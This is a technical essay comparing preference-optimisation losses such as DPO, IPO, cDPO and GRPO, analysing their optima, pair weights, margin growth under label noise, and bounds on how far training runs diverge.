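The claim about optimal policies also fails for DPO and cDPO. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and judges prefer A 90% of the time. DPO's expected loss is smallest when the margin $m$ in favour of A satisfies $\sigma(\beta m)=0.9$, which gives $m=22.0$ at $\beta=0.1$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, cDPO in effect treats the preference as 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and its expected loss is smallest at a margin of 15.2.

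The two ideal policies agree in that both raise A's probability relative to B's. But suppose the reference policy gives A a log-probability 18 lower than B's, which is quite possible for long responses. DPO's ideal policy then makes A about 50 times more probable than B, while cDPO's leaves B about 17 times more probable than A. On a pair that judges always label the same way, only cDPO has a minimum at a finite margin. The standard form doesn't capture these differences because $\Phi$ describes how a method scores a given policy, not which policy minimises the loss.

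Opal is inconsistent about where the loss function belongs. Gaikwad merges the loss into the Link when proving that every reducible method has a standard form. The monotonicity condition should then exclude both IPO and cDPO, because their losses fall to a minimum and then rise. Yet the paper marks IPO as monotone, and its appendix does not check squared or smoothed losses.

One could instead read the Link as excluding the loss. Every loss would then pass the test, but DPO and IPO would place responses on the same scale, apart from the factor beta, so they should count as equivalent. Neither reading groups cDPO with DPO while keeping IPO separate.

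The pair-independence condition has the opposite fault, because it separates methods that share an optimum. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can represent any distribution, multiplying DPO's loss on each pair by a fixed positive weight that varies from pair to pair doesn't change the optimum, because every pair's expected loss is still minimised at the same policy. The reweighted loss nevertheless fails the condition, while label smoothing satisfies it despite moving the optimum.

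If judges don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, there may be no policy that satisfies every pair at once, and the optimum depends on the weights and on which responses are compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimum for each way of sampling responses, but that this optimum generally has no explicit formula, whereas IPO's does. Comparing the two optimal policies would therefore usually require computing DPO's numerically.

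### Same ranking, different form

Gaikwad's proof also treats two methods as having the same form whenever they rank responses in the same order. Methods with the same form do rank responses in the same order, but the converse is false. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 rank three responses in the same order as scores of 10, 1 and 0, but after centring they become (1, 0, −1) and (6.3, −2.7, −3.7).

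Let $P$ again be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. SimPO's score is proportional to $\log P$, and ORPO compares responses by $\log(P/(1-P))$. Both quantities rise with $P$, so SimPO and ORPO always rank a pair of responses the same way. That may be why they share a form in Opal, though the appendix doesn't derive it. But their scores are not proportional. Between responses with $P$ of 0.8 and 0.5, $\log P$ differs by 0.47 and $\log(P/(1-P))$ by 1.39. Between responses with $P$ of 0.2 and 0.125, $\log P$ again differs by 0.47, but $\log(P/(1-P))$ differs by only 0.56.

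The comparison also leaves out ORPO's supervised term. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Gaikwad described ORPO as "offset-regularized" and identical in form to DPO whenever the offset was constant. The procedure's result for a method depends heavily on which parts of the method's formula one includes.

### GRPO's moving weights

GRPO works on groups of responses. For each prompt, the current policy generates $G$ responses and a reward function scores them. Each response then gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

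$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Training raises the log-probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers it for responses with negative advantages, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The full method also clips large changes and may penalise divergence from a reference policy.

Gaikwad's example against GRPO uses four responses to one prompt, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only $a$ and $b$, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so their advantages are 1 and −1, a gap of 2.0. If it contains all four, the mean is 0.425 and the standard deviation is 0.438, so the advantages of $a$ and $b$ are 1.31 and 0.40, a gap of 0.91. (Gaikwad rounds the standard deviation to 0.45 and gets 0.89.) The advantage of $b$ also changes sign, so training pushes $b$ down in the group of two and up in the group of four.

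The gap between $a$ and $b$ depends on the other rewards in the group as well as the group's size. If $d$ had a reward of −2.0, the gap in the group of four would shrink to 0.34.

Unlike GRPO, RLOO subtracts the average reward of the *other* responses in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this is the same as subtracting the group's mean and multiplying by $G/(G-1)$. The mean cancels when you subtract one response's advantage from another's, so the advantages of $a$ and $b$ differ by 0.53 in every group of four, whatever the other two rewards are. With a fixed group size, RLOO therefore passes the test that led Gaikwad to reject GRPO.

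There is a further difficulty in setting GRPO's advantage gap beside DPO's margin. The margin measures the policy, whereas an advantage is a number that multiplies a gradient, so its proper counterpart in DPO is the pair weight. A little algebra makes the comparison exact. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, GRPO's step before any clipping or penalty is

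$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i\,g_i=\frac1{G^2}\sum_{r_i>r_j}(A_i-A_j)\,(g_i-g_j)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the pair directions for all pairs with unequal rewards. Each pair's weight is its advantage gap divided by $G^2$. The direction from $b$ to $a$ has a weight of 0.5 in the group of two and 0.057 in the group of four, where the sum also includes five other pairs.

DPO's pair weights also differ between pairs with the same prompt, because they depend on the margin, so DPO would also fail pair-independence if one applied it to the weights in the gradient. The witness does show that GRPO's weight on a pair depends on the rewards of the other responses in the group, whereas DPO's weight depends only on the log-probabilities of the two responses in the pair.

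### Equivalent "up to positive weighting"

The case for equivalence starts from the same sum of pair directions. It is simplest when each response is either correct, with reward 1, or incorrect, with reward 0. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, each correct one has advantage $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each incorrect one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. As Bay and Yearick prove, the step on that prompt is then

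$$s\,\big(\bar g_+-\bar g_-\big),\qquad s=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of the correct and incorrect responses. With two correct responses out of eight, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58 and $s$ is 0.43. The difference between the two averages equals the average of the twelve pair directions that lead from an incorrect response to a correct one. If all eight responses are correct, or all are wrong, the step is zero.

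Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, derive the same formula and compare it with DPO's gradient, which is also a sum of pair directions with positive weights. In their theorem, they call the two methods equivalent "up to positive weighting", assuming correct-or-incorrect rewards, no clipping and at least one response of each kind in every group. They conclude that DPO keeps GRPO's optimisation direction while avoiding the need to generate new responses throughout training.

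The proof shows that the two gradients lie in the same cone, the set of all sums of pair directions with positive multipliers. That cone can be wide enough for the gradients to point in very different directions. Suppose two pair directions are 150 degrees apart, and one method puts nearly all its weight on the first pair while another puts nearly all of it on the second. The two gradients are then close to 150 degrees apart, even though the methods differ only in the positive weights they give the pairs.

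The two gradients can also point in very similar directions. At DPO's first step, they are exactly parallel when the dataset consists of every correct–incorrect pair from a single group. With two prompts, one with four correct responses out of eight and the other with one out of eight, GRPO weights their average pair directions by 0.50 and 0.33. If DPO weights the two prompts equally, and the two averages are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity is still 0.98. The theorem holds both in this case and in the 150-degree one.

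The gradients of GRPO and DPO share a cone only while both methods use the same responses. GRPO keeps generating new responses as the policy changes, while DPO usually trains on a fixed set. In Truong and colleagues' own experiments, DPO scored below a GRPO-based method on all four benchmarks where they compared the two.

Clipping can move GRPO's step off the pair direction. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, include clipping in their derivation and find that it acts on the two responses in a pair separately. GRPO stops pushing a correct response's probability up once it has risen by more than a set fraction since the policy generated the response. It stops pushing an incorrect response's probability down after a comparable fall. If only the correct response has reached its limit, the step on that pair follows $-g_r$ alone. If $g_c$ and $g_r$ are also perpendicular and equally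 long, the step's cosine similarity with the pair direction is 0.71. No response has reached its limit immediately after sampling, so the theorem describes the first step better than later steps on the same responses.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, reach a similar conclusion with a looser argument. They call a loss contrastive if its gradient combines a term for preferred responses with an opposing term for rejected ones, each with coefficients that depend on the loss. Both GRPO and DPO qualify, so they infer that the two optimise the same underlying objective. But because the definition doesn't restrict the coefficients, it also includes pointwise losses whose gradients depart from the pair direction, and even supervised fine-tuning, if the coefficients on rejected responses are set to zero.

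GRPO most resembles DPO in the version Wu and colleagues propose, which has only two responses per group. If one response is right and the other wrong, their advantages are 1 and −1; otherwise both are 0. This version still differs from DPO because it divides each response's gradient by its length, so when the lengths are unequal, its gradient lies along the same line as SimPO's instead of DPO's. It also gives every mixed pair the same weight until clipping takes effect, while DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows.

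In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics problems with groups of two and of sixteen. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance with 12.5% as many generated responses. This is good evidence that GRPO doesn't need large groups, but the comparison didn't include DPO. Some individual results also differed by more than the average. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, one model's rate of solving a problem within 32 attempts was 47% after training with pairs and 56% with groups of sixteen. The competition has only 30 problems, so this difference may be noise.

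Changing the group size also changes the weights. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, a group of two contains one correct and one incorrect response with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the average weight on the prompt is $p(1-p)$. In very large groups the weight is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With groups of two, a prompt with a 5% success rate therefore gets 19% of the weight of a prompt with a 50% success rate. With very large groups, it gets 44%. Wu and colleagues regard this scaling as a design choice whose benefit is unsettled.

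Bay and Yearick show the effect of such a choice by comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation. This changes the weight on each prompt from $s$ to $s^2$ but leaves every pair direction unchanged. In the limit of large groups, Dr. GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average success rate $p$, while GRPO does so on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Both objectives are highest when every answer is correct, but they weight progress on each prompt differently. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the gradient that comes from the easiest and hardest problems, from 13.9% to 24.7%.

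They also simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each reduced to a single adjustable success probability. GRPO improved the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The two methods are equivalent under the theorem because they differ only in positive weights. The simulation isolates the effect of those weights because, unlike in a language model, progress on one prompt can't help or hurt another.

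## How the pair weight decides where training stops

If a dataset contained only one pair, DPO and IPO would move the policy along the same path, but possibly at different speeds and to different stopping points. Xu and colleagues calculate the speed and stopping point by tracking the margin of a single pair during training. Real runs have thousands of pairs whose updates interfere with one another, so the calculation is an idealisation, but it has an exact solution.

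### An equation for the margin

As Yuan and colleagues calculated, a small step on one pair changes its margin in proportion to the pair weight, written $w(m)$ here, and to the squared length of the pair direction. If the steps are so small that training is effectively continuous, the margin changes at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = w(m)\,\lVert g_c-g_r\rVert^2$$

In Xu and colleagues' model, the policy has only two responses. Each has one adjustable score, and the difference between the scores is the policy's log-ratio. The pair direction is $(1,-1)$, whose squared length is always 2. If we choose a unit of time that absorbs this 2 and the learning rate, we get $dm/dt = w(m)$.

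For DPO the equation is $dm/dt = \beta/(1+e^{\beta m})$. Substituting $u=e^{\beta m}$ turns it into $du/dt=\beta^2u/(1+u)$, and integrating from a margin of zero gives

$$u+\log u=\beta^2t+1$$

Once $u$ is large, $\log u$ is negligible beside it, so $u\approx\beta^2t$ and

$$m(t)\approx\frac1\beta\log(\beta^2t)$$

The margin never stops growing, but it slows down severely. At $\beta=0.1$, each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 23.

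For IPO, Xu and colleagues write $\tau$ where the earlier formula had beta, and they multiply the loss by $\tau^2$. The weight becomes $\tau-2\tau^2m$, which falls in a straight line and reaches zero at $1/(2\tau)$. Starting from zero, the margin is

$$m(t)=\frac{1}{2\tau}\left(1-e^{-2\tau^2t}\right)$$

With $\beta=\tau=0.1$, the two solutions give these margins:

| Time $t$ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
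| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 92.1 | 5.0 |

IPO leads at first because its initial weight is 0.1 and DPO's is 0.05. DPO overtakes it at about $t=96$. These speeds depend on the scale of each loss. Without the factor $\tau^2$, IPO would move 100 times faster but still stop at 5.

A margin of 5 is already a large change. If the reference gives the two responses equal probability, a policy with that margin chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. At a margin of 46, it chooses the rejected one with a probability of about $10^{-20}$.

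### One path, different stops

DPO and IPO share a pair direction at every setting of the parameters, so on one pair, runs from the same starting point follow the same curve at different speeds. IPO converges to the point on that curve where its weight is zero, and DPO passes through it. With $\tau=0.1$, the margin there is 5, which DPO reaches at about $t=115$, so stopping DPO then gives the policy that IPO converges to. With $\tau=0.01$, the target margin is 50, which DPO reaches at about $t=15{,}000$.

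The other pairwise losses that measure the margin against the reference also follow the curve. With $\beta=0.1$, the hinge loss moves along it at constant speed and stops at a margin of 10, while conservative DPO with $\varepsilon=0.1$ stops at about 22. Changing $\beta$ in DPO changes only how fast training moves along the curve.

This argument also holds outside the two-response model. In a real network, the pair direction changes in length and orientation as the parameters move, but it changes in the same way for every loss of the form $f(m)$. The argument assumes small steps of plain gradient descent, since a large step could, for example, carry IPO past its target.

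The two-response model alone would make even more methods look alike, including supervised fine-tuning. With only two responses, raising one's probability lowers the other's by the same amount, so supervised fine-tuning also follows the curve. In a language model, the extra probability can come from any of the other possible responses, so supervised fine-tuning can take a different path.

With two pairs, stopping DPO early no longer reproduces the policy that IPO converges to, even if the pairs don't interfere with each other. Suppose their pair directions are perpendicular and one is twice as long as the other, so that its margin moves four times as fast. IPO eventually brings both margins to 5. Under DPO, the slower pair's margin is only 1.4 when the faster pair's reaches 5, and by the time the slower pair's reaches 5, the faster pair's is about 14.

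In practice, DPO runs also stop, because they run out of steps or the gradient becomes negligible. Kruzhilov models this with a gradient threshold below which a pair's margin stops changing, which gives DPO a finite stopping margin too.

### The argument for a built-in stop

IPO has a target because its inventors thought DPO needed one. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that the KL penalty in DPO loses its force when preferences are nearly certain. If judges prefer the chosen response with probability $p$, DPO's ideal margin is

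$$m^*_{\text{DPO}}=\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds on the right rise steeply as $p$ approaches 1. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the margin as raising it from 50% to 91%. At $p=1$ the ideal margin is infinite for every value of the penalty strength beta, so the ideal policy never gives the rejected response.

A dataset contains only a few labels per pair, often just one, so the labels can be unanimous even when judges in general would disagree. If 80% of judges would prefer the better response, three judges will all prefer it about half the time, and the data will then show a preference of 100%. With a single label, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%.

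According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the older RLHF procedure avoids the worst of this by accident. The reward model would need infinite rewards to fit such labels perfectly, but in practice its rewards stay finite, partly because developers regularise it. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection.

Their remedy is to maximise the probability of winning a comparison instead of its log-odds. The ideal policy then multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{q/\tau}$, where $q$ is the response's average win rate against responses drawn from the sampling distribution. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the margin between any two responses can't exceed $1/\tau$. When there are only two responses, the ideal margin is

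$$m^*_{\text{IPO}}=\frac{2p-1}{2\tau}$$

which gives 5 at $p=1$ and $\tau=0.1$. The two formulas differ most where the preferences are strongest:

| Preference $p$ | DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | IPO, $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on toy problems with three responses and no prompt. In one, the data contained each pair once, and the labels ranked the responses consistently. After 18,000 steps, DPO pushed the probability of the top response to 1 at every regularisation strength they tried, while IPO's policy stayed close to the uniform reference when the regularisation was strong. In another, one response never won a comparison, and DPO drove its probability to zero. They left experiments on language models to future work.

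Early stopping has also been suggested as a way to limit DPO's overfitting. On a single pair, it can achieve the same result as IPO if one knows when to stop. IPO's advantage is that its loss includes the target, so nobody has to choose a stopping point for each pair.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO aims for the same margin on every pair in the dataset, however strong the preference really is. If each pair has one label, a pair that judges would split 60–40 has the same target of 5 as a pair they would split 99–1. IPO therefore pushes too hard on the first and, by comparison, too little on the second.

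Limiting the margin on the training pairs also doesn't keep the rest of the policy near the reference. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), models trained on dialogue preferences with DPO and IPO lost significant accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. The paper attributes this to the KL penalty failing in both methods. Limiting the margin constrains only a difference between two log-probabilities, so IPO can reach its target while the model's answers to unrelated questions change.

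### Wrong labels

*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found wrong or ambiguous labels in 20% to 40% of preference data, so a dataset with 10% of its labels flipped is not an extreme case. Xu and colleagues add such errors to the margin equation. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong, the average push on the margin under DPO is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)-\varepsilon\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta m)=\beta\,[\sigma(-\beta m)-\varepsilon]$$

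The right-hand side is conservative DPO's pair weight on clean labels. In expectation, then, training DPO on wrong labels and smoothing correct ones have the same effect. The push is zero at

$$m^*=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

or about 22 for 10% wrong labels at $\beta=0.1$. IPO's stopping point moves to $(1-2\varepsilon)/(2\tau)$, which is 4. Both values already stand in the 90% row above, since labels with 10% errors are right 90% of the time. The noise theorem and the argument about near-certain preferences are the same calculation.

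Xu and colleagues call the change in DPO a phase transition because any amount of label noise makes growth that was unlimited stop at a finite value, whereas noise only shifts the point where IPO stops. In a finite run, the change is gradual. With 1% wrong labels, the fixed point is 46, about where a run on clean labels gets by $t=10{,}000$. The noisy run would have reached 41 by then, so the two would be hard to tell apart. DPO also approaches its fixed point slowly. With 10% wrong labels, the remaining gap eventually shrinks at a rate of 0.0009 per unit of time, compared with 0.02 for IPO.

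The calculation averages the correct and wrong labels as if they belonged to one pair, but in a dataset with one label per pair, no single pair has such an average. A network large enough to memorise individual labels could raise the margins of correctly labelled pairs, and lower those of mislabelled pairs, without limit. The fixed point therefore applies best to a model that has learned what the pairs have in common but hasn't memorised the exceptions. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, by Im and Li, doesn't assume convergence and instead analyses a finite number of steps for a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC.

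Developers who smooth labels usually choose $\varepsilon$ by rule of thumb. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, vary it with the confidence of the labels. Their method sorts past predictions by the model's confidence and smooths more where the labels often differed from the predictions. If judges prefer the chosen response with probability $p$ above one half, the ideal prediction under this scheme is $1-2p+2p^2$. For a 90% preference this is 82%, the same as with a fixed $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. For a unanimous preference it is 100%, compared with 90% under fixed smoothing. The adaptive method therefore removes the finite stopping point for unanimous pairs, which are the ones that worried Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues.

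### Margins in actual runs

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 MATH problems, each with a verified correct and an incorrect solution. They used low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen original weights, and set $\beta=\tau=0.1$. At step 2,000, DPO's margin was 1,540, while IPO's oscillated around 5.

DPO also ended with much larger margins than IPO on other data. DPO's margins ended at 465 on the full MATH training set, 257 on GSM8K and 160 on MBPP, a set of programming problems, while IPO's ended at 0.4, 8.5 and 1.1. On six further models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral and DeepSeek families, DPO's margins ended between 204 and 629 and IPO's between 0.5 and 7.2. Repeating the main experiment with four random seeds gave DPO margins of 785, 2,219, 152 and 348 at step 1,000, and IPO margins between 4.9 and 7.1.

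IPO's margins stay small and DPO's grow large, as the theory predicts. The predicted stopping point is less well supported, because an IPO margin of 0.5 is a tenth of the target. When Xu and colleagues varied $\tau$ to set targets of 50, 25, 10, 5 and 2.5, the measured margins were 45.9, 26.2, 8.0, 3.3 and 4.9, which missed the targets by 33% on average. They attribute the shortfall at the highest target to the limit of 1,000 steps and the excess at the lowest to measurement noise.

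DPO's final margins were 1,041, 114, 97 and 64 with 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% wrong labels. The formula with $\beta=0.1$ predicts 29, 22 and 14 for the three noisy runs. Xu and colleagues replace $\beta$ with a single fitted value, $\beta/4.4$, which raises the predictions to 130, 97 and 61, fairly close to the measured margins. That value doesn't carry over to other amounts of data. At full scale the fitted value was about $\beta/1.9$, and they have no way to predict it in advance. It is also unclear from the final margins whether training had stopped increasing them in the noisy runs or they were still rising slowly.

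The evidence for logarithmic growth is weaker than the evidence that DPO passes IPO's target. Xu and colleagues fitted the curve $u+\log u=at+c$ to DPO's margin and report that it accounts for 85% of the variation ($R^2=0.85$). But a logarithmic law with the constant $\beta/4.4$ can't describe a clean run that reaches 1,540. Under that law, getting from a margin of 500 to 1,540 would take about 18 billion times as long as getting to 500, and the whole run lasted 2,000 steps. In a smaller test on a DeepSeek model, the margin with two responses per prompt grew from 11 at step 50 to 156 at step 300. That is faster than linear, perhaps partly because the learning rate was still rising during the first 50 steps. A logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line with four and sixteen responses per prompt, but worse with eight, and each fit had only six points.

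Something other than a pair's own weight must be producing such large margins. At a margin of 1,540 with $\beta=0.1$, DPO's weight is about $10^{-68}$, which is effectively zero. Pairs that the model hasn't yet learned can still raise the margins of learned pairs through the parameters they share. The optimiser may also contribute. All these runs used a version of Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size and so keeps taking sizeable steps as the gradient shrinks. Xu and colleagues argue that on a single pair this rescaling changes how fast the margin moves but not the point where the weight is zero. They don't claim that the logarithmic rate still holds, and they acknowledge that interactions between pairs can move the stopping point.

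### Does the stopping point matter?

If it does, models that stop at very different margins should perform differently. Xu and colleagues varied the stop directly by adding label smoothing to SimPO, which otherwise has none. They trained an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 pairs, with one run per setting:

| Smoothing $\varepsilon$ | Predicted stop | Final margin | Best accuracy |
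|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 1,605 | 52% |
| 0.03 | 35 | 1,264 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 29 | 832 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 455 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 341 | 51% |

The final margins follow the predicted order but are 20 to 36 times the predicted size. A difference in units may explain part of the gap, since the predicted stopping point for SimPO is a margin per token. Accuracy hardly changes while the final margin falls to about a fifth. Xu and colleagues infer that having a finite stopping point matters more than where that point is.

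Accuracy may be flat because the models learned too little for the setting to make much difference. Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy on UltraFeedback is how often the model gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. If the table uses the same measure, guessing would score 50%, and none of the five runs learned much that transferred to new pairs.

Xu and colleagues also report a correlation of only about 0.13 between margin and accuracy on AIME, and they say their theory cannot predict a model's quality from its margin. The models had little room to differ on this test too, as DPO scored only about 12%.

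Their best comparison of finished models uses IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions. After training on UltraFeedback with five seeds each, DPO and IPO scored 65.1% and 64.2% on the DeepSeek model, 60.6% and 59.7% on a Qwen model, and 71.9% and 70.3% on a Mistral model. DPO scored higher on all three, but only by 0.9 to 1.6 points, and the standard deviation between seeds reached 1.4. Changing the pair weight to add a stop had small and opposite effects on DPO and SimPO. Conservative DPO, which in theory stops between DPO and IPO, scored about one point below DPO on average. Adding a stop to SimPO raised its average score by 1.1 points, mostly because of a 2.6-point gain on the Mistral model.

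In one experiment, larger margins did generally go with higher accuracy. Xu and colleagues multiplied the rejected response's log-ratio in DPO by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which moves the update off the pair direction unless $\gamma=1$. They measured accuracy on 50 hard examples from the MATH training set. At $\gamma=0$ the final margin was 58 and accuracy was 66%. Across the other settings, margins of 249, 278, 304, 398, 493, 864 and 1,067 went with accuracies of 88%, 91%, 92%, 96%, 98%, 100% and 98%, respectively. Accuracy rose with the margin except at the largest one, but the model had trained on these pairs. Accuracy again means ranking the correct solution above the incorrect one, which a larger margin makes more likely almost by definition.

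Xu and colleagues also tried moving the point where training stops by refreshing the reference, which means replacing it with a copy of the current policy. This sets every margin back to zero and restores DPO's weight to its initial value, so a pair that had almost stopped moving starts to move again. On mathematics pairs generated by the DeepSeek model itself, DPO's best accuracy was 50% with a fixed reference, 68% when the reference was refreshed every 2,000 steps, and 73% when it was refreshed every 200 steps. On a single pair, a refresh would move DPO further along the same curve and give IPO a new target 5 units beyond the point it had reached.

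## How small gradient differences build up over many pairs and steps

On a single pair, DPO and IPO follow the same curve through parameter space and differ only in speed and stopping point. With thousands of pairs, few losses meet the condition for following the same curve.

### When two losses share a path

Suppose that at every setting of the parameters, the full-batch gradient of loss B is a positive multiple of loss A's:

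$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)=c(\theta)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_A(\theta),\qquad c(\theta)>0$$

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, run B obeys $d\theta/dt=-c(\theta)\nabla\mathcal{L}_A(\theta)$. If we rescale run B's time so that $ds=c(\theta)\,dt$, this becomes $d\theta/ds=-\nabla\mathcal{L}_A(\theta)$, which is the equation for run A. Two runs from the same starting point therefore follow the same path at different speeds.

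Squaring DPO's average loss over the dataset would meet the condition, because it multiplies the whole gradient by twice that loss. Transforming each pair's loss separately instead gives each pair its own multiplier. If the pair directions are linearly independent, two losses of the form $f(m)$ have parallel full-batch gradients only where the ratio of their weights is the same on every pair. For two pairs with margins of 0 and 20 at $\beta=0.1$, IPO's weight is 200 times DPO's on the first pair and about −2,500 times DPO's on the second.

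Sharing parameters also means that each pair moves the others. Xu and colleagues extend their margin equation to $N$ pairs. Writing $v_i$ for the pair direction of pair $i$ and $w$ for the pair weight, the margin of pair $j$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dm_j}{dt}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(m_i)\;v_i\cdot v_j$$

The term with $i=j$ is the single-pair equation, and the other terms are the effects of the other pairs in the dataset. Suppose DPO with $\beta=0.1$ has raised one pair's margin to 50 while a second pair's margin is still 0, and the two pair directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.1. The first pair's own gradient raises its margin at a rate of 0.0007, but the second pair's gradient lowers it at a rate of 0.005. If the second pair's margin stayed at 0, the first pair's margin would fall to 29. Under IPO, a pair at its target of 5 would fall only to 4.5 in the same situation,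 because IPO's weight grows quickly as a margin drops below the target.

### From angle to distance

A cosine similarity close to 1 suggests that the remaining difference is negligible, but cosine is a forgiving measure. If two gradients have the same length and cosine similarity $c$, the length of their difference, as a fraction of their own length, is

$$\sqrt{2-2c}$$

| Cosine similarity | Angle | Relative difference |
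|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 4% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 14% |
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 20% |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 45% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 100% |

The cosine of 0.98 between DPO's and conservative DPO's gradients at margins of 0 and 20 thus leaves a difference of 20%. Changing the learning rate doesn't reduce this difference much. Rescaling one gradient to bring it as close as possible to the other still leaves a difference of $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the other's length, where $c$ is the cosine. This is 14% at a cosine of 0.99 and 44% at 0.9.

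Small gradient differences build up most when they keep pointing the same way. Suppose one run takes 1,000 equal steps in a straight line, and every step of a second run differs from the first run's by 14%. If the difference always points the same way, the runs end up apart by 14% of the distance they travelled. If it points in a random direction each time, most of it cancels and the gap is about 0.45%. Noise from small batches is closer to the random case, but a change of loss is closer to the consistent one, because a pair that gets too little weight at one step usually gets too little at the next.

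### How far apart two runs can get

The straight-line calculation leaves out a feedback effect. Once the runs have separated, each computes its gradient at a different point, so the gradients can differ even if the losses are nearly the same. Grönwall's inequality, a standard tool for differential equations, bounds how far this feedback can push the runs apart.

Let the two runs start together and follow $d\theta_A/dt=-\nabla\mathcal{L}_A(\theta_A)$ and $d\theta_B/dt=-\nabla\mathcal{L}_B(\theta_B)$. Assume that the two gradients, computed at the same point, never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ along run B. Assume also that $\nabla\mathcal{L}_A$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between any two points. Write $D$ for the distance between the runs. It can't grow faster than the difference between their velocities, so

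$$\frac{dD}{dt}\le\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_A(\theta_A)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_A(\theta_B)\rVert+\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_A(\theta_B)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_B(\theta_B)\rVert\le LD+\varepsilon$$

Multiplying by $e^{-Lt}$ turns this into $\frac{d}{dt}(De^{-Lt})\le\varepsilon e^{-Lt}$. Integrating from $D=0$ gives

$$D(t)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{L}\left(e^{Lt}-1\right)$$

For short times this is about $\varepsilon t$, as if there were no feedback. Later it grows exponentially.

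A much better bound holds if $\mathcal{L}_A$ is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction with curvature at least $\mu$. Then $\nabla\mathcal{L}_A$ pulls separated points back together. In symbols,

$$(\theta_A-\theta_B)\cdot\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_A(\theta_A)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_A(\theta_B)\big)\ge\mu D^2$$

Differentiating $\frac12D^2$ and using this inequality gives $D\,\frac{dD}{dt}\le-\mu D^2+\varepsilon D$. Dividing by $D$ and integrating as before,

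$$D(t)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\left(1-e^{-\mu t}\right)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}$$

However long training lasts, the runs stay within $\varepsilon/\mu$ of each other. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and both $L$ and $\mu$ equal to 1, the limits are:

| Time $t$ | No feedback, $\varepsilon t$ | Grönwall | Strongly convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 220 | 0.010 |
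| 20 | 0.20 | 4.9 million | 0.010 |

The Grönwall bound grows exponentially, so it soon stops being useful. If neither gradient is ever longer than 1, each run travels at most 10 by $t=10$, so two runs from the same start can't be more than 20 apart. But no better bound follows from the Grönwall assumptions alone. On the loss $-\frac12x^2$, a run that starts at the maximum, $x=0$, stays there, while a run from the same point with 0.01 added to its gradient moves away at exactly the exponential rate in the bound.

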